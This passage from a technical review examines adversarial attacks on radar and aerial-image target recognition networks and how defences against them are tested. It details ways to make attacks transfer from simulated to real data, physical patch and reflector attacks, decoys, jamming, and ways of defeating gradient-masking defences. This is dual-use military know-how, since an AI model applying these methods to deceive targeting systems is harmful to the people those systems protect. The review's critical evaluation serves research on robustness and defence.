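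### A high score does not require an accurate image

Camus and colleagues also varied how densely Salsa traces its rays. Accuracy was about 85% with one ray per cm². It fell only to 79.5% with one ray per 100 cm², even though the vehicles' radar signatures were noticeably worse. A network can evidently recognise most vehicles from images in which much of the detail is wrong.

*SynSAR* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial towns and landscapes and simulates X-band radar images of them. Five programs that align radar images with optical ones all did better on real images after training on SynSAR than after training on real pairs, by 3.5 to 35.6 percentage points. Song, Chen and colleagues also built 3D models of 60 sites in Amsterdam from public maps and laser scans, simulated each site and compared the result with a satellite image taken from the same direction. The correlation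 was 0.37 after they averaged the images over blocks of 2 m, so the simulation accounted for about 14% of the variation in the real image. The correlation was about −0.12 when the satellite image was taken from the opposite direction. SynSAR therefore captures the effect of viewing direction but misses most of the detail.

Some uses of a simulator need more detailed physics than others. Song and colleagues switched off parts of SynSAR and found that once echoes appeared in the right places, further physical detail improved alignment very little. Land-cover mapping also needed realistic scattering and multiple bounces. These raised its score from 17.5 to 23.4, but training on real images gave 36.7. Attack testing probably needs more accurate physics than either task, because an attack may depend on the exact brightness of a few pixels.

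### Do attacks cross the gap?

Bowen Peng and colleagues tested digital attacks on the SAMPLE dataset in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. The attacker trains a substitute network on the simulated images and computes a perturbation for each one, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. The experimenters then add each perturbation to the paired measured image and test the result on networks trained on measured images.

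Bowen Peng's team first ran PGD with a ResNet-18 substitute trained on measured images, and ten other networks misclassified 51.87% of the attacked images on average. With a substitute trained on simulated images, the average over eleven networks was 24.97%. Five other attacks lost between 41% and 50% of their success when the substitute was trained on simulated images instead of measured ones. Random noise within the same limit caused errors on less than 0.2% of images. These percentages are of all images, but they are almost identical to fooling rates because the networks' clean accuracies were 99.78% to 100%. The networks had trained on all the measured images, including the ones under attack.

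The team's method for improving transfer is the transferability estimation attack (TEA). An attacker without measured images cannot check whether a perturbation will work on them, so TEA uses noisy copies of the simulated images as a stand-in. It scores a substitute network on whether its gradients point in similar directions for an image and its noisy copy, and on whether they stay close to those of the original substitute. TEA fine-tunes the network's weights to improve the first score. It then searches for the best average of the two scores by adjusting how smoothly the network's units respond and how much weight its shortcut connections have. Over 100 random settings of these two adjustments, the average had a correlation of 0.85 with the attack's actual success, and 0.94 after fine-tuning.

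TEA raised PGD's success rate from 24.97% to 47.36%, close to the 51.87% achieved by an attacker with measured data. This comparison understates the advantage of measured data, because the gap is wider with a stronger attack. A variant that averages gradients over shifted images reached 56.23% with TEA, against 78.67% with measured data and no TEA. A 2025 follow-up, *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA*, adds a step between TEA's two stages that fine-tunes the substitute on more evenly distributed stand-in data and smooths the boundaries between classes. It reports better transfer than earlier methods across several attacks.

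The substitute's recognition accuracy was a poor guide to attack success. Adding noise to the simulated training images raised its accuracy on measured images from 66.47% to 90.91% but lowered PGD's success rate from 24.97% to 17.56%. In the same tests, the full TEA procedure cut accuracy to 46.82% and raised the attack's success rate to 45.22%. All the tests started from the same simulated images, so neither accuracy nor attack success measures the simulator's quality alone.

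The attacked images are measured, but the perturbations are added digitally. SAMPLE's pairing of simulated and measured images also helps the attacker, because each perturbation goes onto a measured image that shows the same vehicle as its simulated counterpart, from the same direction and in the same position. Bowen Peng's team leaves mismatched directions and imaging settings to future work.

### Simulators that can be differentiated

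A differentiable simulator calculates an image and how each pixel would change if some property of the scene changed slightly. The second calculation is difficult because a ray either hits a surface or misses it, so a small movement of an edge can make a pixel's value jump. *Differentiable SAR Renderer and SAR Target Reconstruction* (Fu and Xu, 2022) replaces these abrupt changes with probabilities. The renderer provides gradients with respect to an object's shape and scattering strength, and Fu and Xu used it to reconstruct objects from simulated images and from measurements by a ground radar.

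Wei, Luomei and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surface Scattering Parameters From SAR Images Using Differentiable Ray Tracing*, keep the shape fixed and fit three parameters at each surface point: the permittivity, which determines how strongly the material reflects; the roughness height h; and the correlation length l, the horizontal distance over which the surface height stays similar. The program renders an image and computes its mean squared difference from a reference image, plus a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring points. It then computes the gradient of this total with respect to the three parameters, adjusts them and renders again.

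An attacker could replace the image difference with the classifier's loss. The simulator would then supply the gradients for every part of a surface at once, whereas SAR-AE-SFP had to estimate them by rendering RaySAR images repeatedly.

In one test, Wei and colleagues simulated a cube with a permittivity of 75, h = 2 mm and l = 1 mm. Starting from a permittivity of 25, h = 5 mm and l = 10 mm, the fit recovered 73.95, 2.09 mm and 1.04 mm. This shows that the gradients and the search work, but it doesn't test whether the scattering model is right, because the same program produced the reference images. The model also should not apply to this cube. It combines two approximations, one for mirror-like and one for diffuse scattering. Wei and colleagues state that the diffuse one requires √2·h/l to be below 0.3, but here it is 2.8. They also state that the mirror-like one requires l to be at least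 about a wavelength, and the cube's l is shorter than that.

With measured images, a good fit may still give the wrong parameters. In the diffuse model, brightness is proportional to h² times a factor that depends on the permittivity. For the horizontal polarisation used in the test and an incidence angle of 45°, that factor is 0.72 for a permittivity of 75 and 0.56 for 25. A surface with a permittivity of 25 and a height h of 2.26 mm is as bright as one with 75 and 2 mm. Adding a view at 20° would separate them by only about 0.35 dB, far less than the variation from speckle.

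Errors in the 3D model's shape cause similar trouble. If the model lacks a fuel drum, the fit can compensate by brightening other surfaces that fall in the same pixels. The simulated image then matches from that direction, but the bright patch will be in the wrong place from another. Wei and colleagues also fitted surfaces to measured images and report that this improved simulated images under other viewing conditions, which is a better test than matching the images used for the fit.

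*Multi-view 3D surface reconstruction from SAR images by inverse rendering* (2025) takes an intermediate step by reconstructing surfaces from images made by a different simulator, which does not share all the errors of its own renderer. Accurate shapes alone would not make simulated images match measured ones. *mmIR* (2026), which describes a differentiable renderer for millimetre-wave radar rather than SAR, aligned its 3D model with the radar to within a centimetre and attributes most of the remaining mismatch to materials and scattering.

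### Measurements that would validate a simulator for attack testing

A classifier can be trained on simulated images despite errors in the simulator, as long as the errors vary from image to image. Domain randomisation adds errors on purpose, and deleting bright points teaches the network not to rely on any one of them. An attack, by contrast, searches thousands of possible alterations for the one that most affects the classifier. If the simulator makes some corner far too bright, the search is likely to find that corner. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore be wrong about the alterations that an attack selects.

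The most useful test is therefore to measure how an alteration to a vehicle changes its radar image. A radar would record the vehicle with and without the alteration, from the same direction, and the experimenter would compare the measured difference between the two images with the simulated difference. Comparing whole images could hide a failure, because a simulator could get all 10 pixels affected by an alteration wrong and still match the other 99.8% of a 64 × 64 cut-out. Recording the unaltered vehicle twice would show how much of the measured difference comes from repositioning the radar and from noise.

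Simple objects are a good start because their echoes are known. Song and colleagues found that SynSAR's peak radar cross-sections for standard reflectors were within 0.34 dB of theory, but the theory assumes perfect, isolated reflectors. MSTAR includes SLICY, a test object built from simple reflector shapes. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* randomly moves the corner points of a 3D model of SLICY to study how modeling errors affect recognition. The same approach would show how accurate a model of an alteration must be to reliably predict its effect on a classifier. Measurements of a reflector beside a vehicle would then test how well simulations reproduce the bounces between them, which SAIPAS left out.

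The classifier's response needs checking too. An experimenter could simulate a few dozen alterations, including random ones and ones that should have no effect, and record the predicted drop in the classifier's score for the correct class before measuring any of them. If the measured drops ranked the alterations in the same order as the predicted drops, the simulator would be useful for choosing which attacks to test. The set must include alterations optimised in the simulator to fool the classifier, because agreement on random ones would not show whether the optimisation had exploited a simulation error. It should also cover aspect angles that were not used to fit the simulator's parameters.

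## What has been tested with real sensors?

As of late 2026, it appears that still nobody has published an end-to-end flight test of an adversarial attack on SAR recognition. Lemeire and colleagues also make the broader claim that "no attacks against SAR systems have been physically demonstrated". It is hard to be certain, because armed forces need not publish their trials and a short conference paper is easy to miss. But in a separate 2024 survey, Ruan and colleagues also treat practical attacks on SAR as still to come.

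People have long used reflectors and jammers against real radars, but no one seems to have measured an attack designed to fool a recognition network. Researchers have proposed reflectors, "SAR stickers" and electronically switched surfaces for this purpose, but have tested them only in simulation. The closest measurements cover individual components, such as the isolated corner reflectors used to check the echo model behind SAIPAS.

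### Did SATEN use a real attack?

Doom, Szul and Borth (2023), in *SATEN*, create a virtual vehicle by adding the radar returns expected from a vehicle to those from the background, although their title, "SAR adversarial attack using targets", could suggest a field trial. They account for phase when adding the returns, which is more realistic than adding magnitudes as the attacks with scattering centres do.

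The comparison images contain real targets from the SAMPLE V2 dataset, but the virtual vehicles are computed additions. Doom and colleagues describe no transmitter that sent false echoes to a radar, so SATEN is a digital attack on signal data, even if a radar recorded everything else.

Networks trained on real vehicles did not accurately recognise the virtual ones. The method probably leaves traces in the image, since the networks should have recognised perfect copies as easily as real vehicles. With special training, a network distinguished real from virtual vehicles with over 99.9% accuracy and identified the vehicle type with over 99.5%. A real transmitter would leave different traces, such as timing errors, so neither figure predicts how well a network would handle a spoofed radar signal.

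### Printed patches seen from above

Evidence from real measurements is much better for cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns on paper, placed them on or around cars and filmed the cars from above. Two earlier projects had designed patches for aerial images but tested them only digitally.

Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. For each box it proposes, the detector gives an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. They adjusted the printed pattern to lower the highest score in each image, while penalising colours that a printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also varied the patch's size, rotation and brightness during the search.

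Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They used a grey, a white and a blue car, in sun or shade, and some of the street footage shows moving cars. One type of patch covered part of the roof. The other consisted of strips on the ground around the car. To measure the effect, they divided a car's average score with the patch by its average score without it:

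objectness score ratio = (mean score with the patch) / (mean score without it)

A ratio of 0.25 means the score fell by 75%. The table shows these reductions next to the results of digitally pasting the same kinds of patch into photographs. The measured averages weight each combination of car, lighting and motion equally.

| Scene and patch | Optimised, digital (%) | Random, digital (%) | Optimised, measured (%) |
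|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m, on the roof | 71.2 | 29.0 | 66 to 80, average 73 |
| Street, 40 m, around the car | 81.4 | 22.0 | 25 and 57, average 41 |
| Car park, 60 m, on the roof | 87.8 | 51.3 | 25 to 79, average 51 |

When Du and colleagues printed their patches, the roof patches in the street lost none of their effect on average, those in the car park lost about two fifths, and the strips lost about half. The digital and measured figures are not fully comparable, because the digital ones average over all the cars in the test photographs and the measured ones come from only two or three cars. Still, the best patch in the digital tests did worse than the street roof patch once printed, so ranking attacks by their results on edited images can give the wrong order.

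The attack was also weaker in the car park than in the street for the same cars in the same conditions. When stationary in sunlight, the grey car kept 25% of its score in the street and 51% in the car park, while the white car kept 29% and 75%. Greater height may be part of the reason, but the two scenes also had different cameras, backgrounds and patches.

A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. Cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9 without a patch. If the white car started at 0.9, its average score with the patch was about 0.67, still above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to count detections when preparing their data. The detector would then have found the car in most frames.

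The test conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues knew the detector's parameters and optimised each patch on photographs of the scene where they later used it. RAND, in its work on the operational feasibility of such attacks, calls white-box access with digital delivery the attacker's best case. Du and colleagues had white-box access but delivered the patches physically. The sample was also small. At 25 frames per second, the footage with patches lasts less than four minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

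Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks threaten networks that process satellite images, but a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a patch one metre across covers about ten pixels, and the strips would be narrower than a pixel. Most of the fine pattern would blur away. The trial also took place only in clear conditions. Du and colleagues simulated rain, fog and snow, which reduced the effect of the optimised patches by 10 to 11 percentage points.

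### Has anyone repeated the result?

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) appears to reuse the physical results of Du and colleagues (2021). Both papers describe three cars, a street seen from 40 m and a car park seen from 60 m. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores and both frame totals are identical to those from 2021. Only the digital results appear to be new. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites Woo and Lee as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness, so a reader could easily count one trial as two.

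The new digital results include the detector's mean average precision, which was 56.22% without patches. An optimised roof patch cut it to 5.98%, and a random one to 20.01%. The random patch therefore caused about 72% of the drop that the optimised one did, possibly because it covered part of the car. For strips around the car, the share was 59%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but these figures do not support that.

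Their advice against simulating weather while optimising a patch also depends on the measure. In all six comparisons, patches optimised without weather lowered objectness scores more, but those optimised with weather lowered mean average precision more. The two measures can differ because a score that drops from 0.9 to 0.6 may change no detections, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 can remove one.

In 2022, Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches in desert scenes and found the attack far harder to carry out than under the conditions of earlier work. They suggested that the real-world threat may be overstated. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* also cites work in which patches meant to hide vehicles became less effective as viewing distance grew, which fits the weaker results from 60 m.

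Other researchers have changed more of the scene. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, put the pattern on the ground around an object, because detectors' attention maps suggested that the surroundings matter. They describe this as the first contextual attack on aerial detection in the physical world, although Du and colleagues had already filmed cars surrounded by printed strips. *CBA* (2023) also uses the background, and criticises earlier attacks for having to cover the target. *Fully covered adversarial camouflage* instead covers the whole object. Its training simulates lighting, the atmosphere and a range of distances, and some of its tests are physical. It scores success over time, which suits drone video better than scoring single frames, because an operator who sees a car in one frame out of ten still knows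 it is there.

### Car radars and other short-range sensors

Researchers can test short-range radar in a car park or a laboratory, without an aircraft. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked millimetre-wave sensing with tags made of metamaterials, which are structured to change how waves reflect. The tags alter the echo so that the radar misjudges an object's distance, angle or speed. Because the attack deceives the sensor, it would mislead any software that relied on those measurements, with or without a neural network.

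*TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an adversarial attack on recognition. It targets neural networks that detect vehicles in car-radar data, and Zhu and colleagues report that they fooled these networks with two small reflecting objects mounted on a vehicle. This makes the general idea behind SAIPAS more plausible, since a few passive objects can apparently change what a network detects in radar data.

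The result does not carry over directly to SAR. A car radar typically works at a wavelength of about 4 mm and a distance of tens of metres, and it produces a sparse set of returns many times a second. An imaging radar may be kilometres from its target. A small object that dominates a car radar's sparse returns might be one bright point among many in a SAR image. The object also has to keep reflecting as intended while the radar moves along the whole aperture.

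### Range profiles and micro-Doppler

Research on range profiles often starts from real recordings, which can make an attack look more physical than it is. In all four attacks that Gao and colleagues list, the researchers changed the stored profile, so these are digital attacks on measured data. Three of them use a standard set of profiles of three aircraft, the Yak-42, the Cessna Citation S/II and the An-26, which a ground radar recorded while they were flying. The fourth uses profiles reconstructed from MSTAR images.

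Three of the attacks change every range cell, which would require controlling the echo from the whole length of the aircraft. The fourth changes only selected cells. Gao and colleagues consider it easier to carry out physically but point out that it ignores the target's orientation. When an aircraft turns, its parts move to different distances from the radar, so a reflector on the wing would shift in range relative to the fuselage and its echo would fall in another cell.

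The same distinction applies to micro-Doppler signatures. In a measured attack, the radar would have to record something that really moved differently, such as a person with an altered gait or a drone with modified rotors.

### Decoys, jammers and stripes in satellite images

Objects and signals on the ground can change a SAR image. Space agencies calibrate their satellites by setting up corner reflectors of known size, or transponders that amplify the radar's pulse and send it back, and checking that each appears in the image with the expected brightness and position. The reflectors in SAIPAS would therefore show up in a real image if they faced the radar and nothing blocked them, but it is uncertain how a classifier would respond to them.

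Armies use the same effect for deception. In August 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that Russian forces had almost certainly put pyramid-shaped radar reflectors in the river near the damaged Antonivskyi bridge at Kherson, probably to hide the bridge from SAR imagery and possibly from missile guidance. A row of bright points beside a bridge could confuse a human analyst, a simple matching program or a neural network. The ministry gave no measure of how well the reflectors worked.

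Radar camouflage nets are designed to absorb or scatter radar waves, which weakens the vehicle's echo or blurs its outline. A classifier may then fail for lack of information, as with the faded vehicles in SAR-AE-SFP. Such a failure would not reveal a weakness specific to neural networks.

Radio interference is the easiest alteration to find in public data. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites operate at about 5.4 GHz, a frequency some military ground radars also use. When such a radar transmits as a satellite passes, bright stripes appear across the satellite's image. In 2022, the investigative group Bellingcat released a tool that uses these stripes to look for active military radars. The interference is usually unintentional, and it obscures part of the scene but also reveals roughly where the transmitter is.

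A jammer can deliberately cause stripes in satellite images without knowing anything about the classifier. The ship-detection attack of Zhang and colleagues would require a far more precisely controlled signal, and the stripes are not evidence that anyone can transmit one.

### Does an optimised attack beat a plain decoy?

Suppose a radar records a tank with four optimised reflectors beside it, and the classifier labels the tank a truck. The experiment would be the first of its kind, but it would not show why the classifier failed. Any four reflectors might have had the same effect, or the classifier might have mislabelled the tank without any reflectors.

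The choice of defence depends on which explanation is right. If any bright object causes the error, training on cluttered scenes may be enough to fix it, and an attacker needs no access to the network. If only an optimised layout causes it, the attacker must know something about the network, and the defender has reason to keep its details secret. SAIPAS's comparison with random layouts favours the second explanation, but no one has yet tested it with SAR measurements.

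In the optical trial, Du and colleagues tested random patches only digitally. The printed optimised patches reduced scores in the car park by 51% on average, the same as random patches did in the digital test. The optimised pattern may still have helped there, since random patches might also have lost some of their effect in print, but the footage is not enough to determine whether it did. The street results are stronger evidence that optimisation helped, because the printed patches reduced scores by 73%, well above the 29% for random patches in edited images.

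A decoy can also succeed in ways that a fooling rate does not measure. An enemy may waste missiles on three convincing fake tanks even if the classifier labels the real one correctly. An adversarial attack would have to have some advantage over ordinary deception, such as needing fewer objects or being harder for people to notice. Measuring that advantage requires testing both against the same sensor and classifier.

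The table summarises the evidence by sensor.

| Sensor | Alteration | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR, vehicle recognition | Simulated reflectors, surfaces and signals | Unaltered vehicles only | No published measured attack on a network |
| SAR, spoofing (Doom and colleagues) | Computed vehicle returns | No transmitted false echoes described | Networks trained on real targets recognised virtual ones poorly |
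| Camera at 40 m (Du and colleagues) | Printed patches on or around two cars | Video from a building | Scores fell 66–80% with roof patches, 25% and 57% with strips |
| Drone camera at 60 m (Du and colleagues) | Printed roof patches on three cars | Video | Scores fell 25–79% |
| Car radar (*TileMask*) | Two small objects on a vehicle | Radar returns | Network-based detection failed |
| Range-profile radar | Edited profiles | Unaltered aircraft | Digital attacks only in the four that Gao and colleagues list |
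| Satellite SAR | Signals from ground radars | Sentinel-1 images | Bright stripes, with no test of a classifier |

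## How well have defences been tested?

Researchers test defences for SAR classifiers against digital and simulated attacks because they lack measured ones. These tests can still be demanding if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Computer vision researchers came to insist on attackers with this knowledge after many defences that looked strong when published soon failed. Radar researchers have only partly adopted this practice.

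### The standard in computer vision

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's robustness, because a better attack may exist. Researchers tighten this bound with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence with simpler ones. The original teams had often reused attacks on earlier defences without adapting them to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

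Automatic tests are still useful as a minimum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 networks from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two networks, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

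RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended networks and lets anyone download more than 80 of them. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy found for each network. One network's accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an adaptive attack, another's from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

RobustBench's main leaderboard tests networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. Bunzel (2026, *VanillaBench*) counted 98 defended networks on it in July 2026, the newest from 2024. The leading network correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best known accuracy under attack is 42.66%. Bunzel also calculated that the CIFAR-10 networks are on average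 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. None of the four leaderboards in Bunzel's study covers radar.

Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Bartoldson et al., in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off there, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

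### How a defence can hide its errors

Gradient masking means that a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the errors. Suppose a picture consists of one pixel with a brightness x between 0 and 1, and a network gives it the score

S = 6.2 − 10x

where a positive score means "tank". The pixel starts at 0.5, so the score is 1.2. The attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.16. Because the slope is −10, the attacker raises x to 0.66, where S is −0.4 and the network outputs "truck".

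Now the defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. The score is then 1.2 for x between 0.45 and 0.55, 0.2 up to 0.65, and −0.8 up to 0.75. Because the score is constant within each of these ranges, FGSM and PGD, starting at 0.5, compute a slope of zero and leave the pixel unchanged, so the experimenter records a successful defence. But the network still answers "truck" at x = 0.66, because x rounds to 0.7 and the score is −0.8.

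An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when calculating the score and ignore it when calculating the slope. The slope is then −10 again, and the attack succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method. For defences that use randomness, the paper averages the gradient over many random draws. It found that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

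Masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying S by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but raises the score at the start to 120. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is then so small that single precision rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a published network on which PGD failed for this reason. One of their PGD versions avoids the problem with a loss based on the ratio of two score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor.

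Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. The first sign can also come from a badly tuned iterative attack, as probably happened in the *SRAW-Attack* experiments on undefended networks.

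### Training on pixels or on scatterers

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, has held up best. It combines the attacker's maximisation with the usual minimisation of the loss:

minimise over the weights: average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet in this way twice, once with PGD changes of up to 4/255 and once with three SMGAA scatterers per image. The table gives each network's accuracy on MSTAR.

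| Attack | No defence (%) | Trained on scatterers (%) | Trained on PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| 1 scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| 2 scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| 3 scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on one kind of attack helped against that attack but hardly at all against the other. Training on scatterers even made the network much weaker against PGD. The same limitation is familiar from work on photographs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over to other kinds of attack and works poorly for large models. A defender therefore has to guess which kind of attack to expect. Peng and colleagues did not report training on both attacks at once, which would be the obvious next step.

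The scatterer result is more convincing because the test attack was stronger than the training attack. To save time, Peng and colleagues trained with one random starting point and 20 steps per image, far fewer than in the full attack. They also seem to have recomputed each attack against the defended network, because the off-diagonal accuracies are lower than transferred SMGAA scatterers would be expected to produce. When three scatterers fooled the network trained on them, its average confidence in the wrong class was still 80.7%, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning.

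AutoAttack would probably lower the 86.5%, though perhaps not by much. A well-known PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests, and the corresponding RobustBench entry has 44.04% under AutoAttack. Testing the scatterer-trained network against SAIPAS's reflectors would be more informative, because their echoes come from a different model.

A network can also seem robust because it relies on the background, which Zhang and colleagues call "negative robustness". OTSA places scatterers on the vehicle, so such a network might do well against it without recognising the vehicle. Defence tests on MSTAR should therefore include changed backgrounds.

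Adversarial training often needs a larger network, which is a problem on an aircraft with limited computing power. *ARMOR* combines adversarial training with hardware design to keep the network fast. *BLTOO-MFFL* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead searches automatically for network designs that balance clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the number of parameters. It reports better results than earlier search methods on two sets of ship images. Such a search needs to test designs against a strong attack, because a weak one would favour designs that merely mask their gradients.

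### Detecting scatterers by uncertainty

A detector tries to flag attacked images so that a person can check them. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. They classify each image several times with weights drawn from these distributions and measure how much the answers disagree:

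uncertainty = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. If every draw gives 50% tank and 50% truck, the image is ambiguous but the draws don't vary, so the uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half the draws give 100% tank and half give 100% truck, the uncertainty is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Ye and colleagues expect the draws to vary more for attacked images because these differ from the training images.

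In tests on three networks, with one to three OTSA scatterers per attack, the detector caught 66% to 86% of attacked images when it was set to allow false alarms on 10% of unaltered images, and 81% to 92% when set to allow 20%. In practice, most alarms would be false. If one image in a hundred had been attacked, 10,000 images would produce 81 to 92 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones at the 20% setting. The method also highlights suspicious pixels, which could help an analyst check an alarm. With 50 pixels highlighted per image, it found 54.9% to 90.7% of the scatterers.

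Ye and colleagues set each alarm threshold using examples of the same attack they then tested, and OTSA was designed only to change the label. Their method was inspired by a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in the code for that 2018 paper, and detection was no better than chance after they corrected them. They also re-examined a claim that a Bayesian network for handwritten digits kept 97.0% accuracy under PGD, and found that it kept only 2.19% when the gradients were calculated correctly.

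Feng and colleagues built a two-stage attack, with 40 steps to change the label and 40 more to lower the network's uncertainty. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of Bayesian network scored 77% to 85% under FGSM but about 20% under the two-stage attack, so the networks were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was enough on its own to lower the scores to between 20% and 23%.

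This doesn't prove that the radar detector would fail. PGD can change every pixel, but OTSA controls only a few scatterers and may not be able to change the label and lower the uncertainty at the same time. Running OTSA with the uncertainty added to its loss would show whether it can, and requires no new radar data.

### Cleaning the input

Other defences try to remove the attack before classification. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) introduces SGCIF-VAE, which uses a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The positions of the vehicle's strong scattering points guide the reconstruction, since an attack should disturb these less than fine texture. Training separates information about the class from other information, which the filter discards. On MSTAR, SGCIF-VAE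 kept over 90% accuracy under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones.

The value of these figures depends on whether the attacker calculated gradients through the filter as well as the classifier, which is unclear from the abstract. An attack calculated on the classifier alone would not account for the defence. SMGAA and OTSA would also be a harder test than small pixel changes, because they add strong scattering points, which are the features that guide the reconstruction.

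In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) protect a network that uses range profiles to classify aircraft and other air targets. They combine fast adversarial training, an autoencoder that removes noise, and a final check for anomalies. On 6,000 measured samples of three target types, the defence cut the attack success rate to 9.2%. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and increased processing time by less than 20%. Shen and colleagues used only digital attacks: FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack.

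A defence that combines fast adversarial training, an autoencoder and an anomaly detector is not necessarily safer than one with a single layer. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacking one or two important parts of a complex defence was often enough to break it, and that many combinations with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Fast adversarial training usually creates its examples with a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step by masking its gradients. An adaptive attack on the combined defence would have to fool the classifier through the autoencoder while keeping the anomaly score low.

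Researchers have proposed diffusion-based purification for optical scenes. It adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise over many steps. The noise may mask a small perturbation, and the model fills in a normal-looking scene. But gradients can vanish over that many steps, and the random noise makes any single gradient unreliable. RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or optimisation loops, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. A convincing test of purification would therefore compute gradients through the whole purifier and average them over many noise draws. It should also count the rare but genuine objects that the purifier removes.

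### Guarantees and voting

Certified defences guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the label, so adaptive attacks within that limit are pointless. However, certification lowers accuracy. One certified network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing is cheaper. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the results. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, nobody can change the outcome with a perturbation whose L2 norm is below

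R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) converts the share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 on images scaled from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. A single SMGAA scatterer changed 88 × 88 images by an average of 2.87 in the same norm. Covering it would take noise of about σ = 0.93 even if 99.9% of the votes agreed, and noise that strong would bury most of the vehicle. Guarantees of this kind suit tiny changes to every pixel better than a few bright objects.

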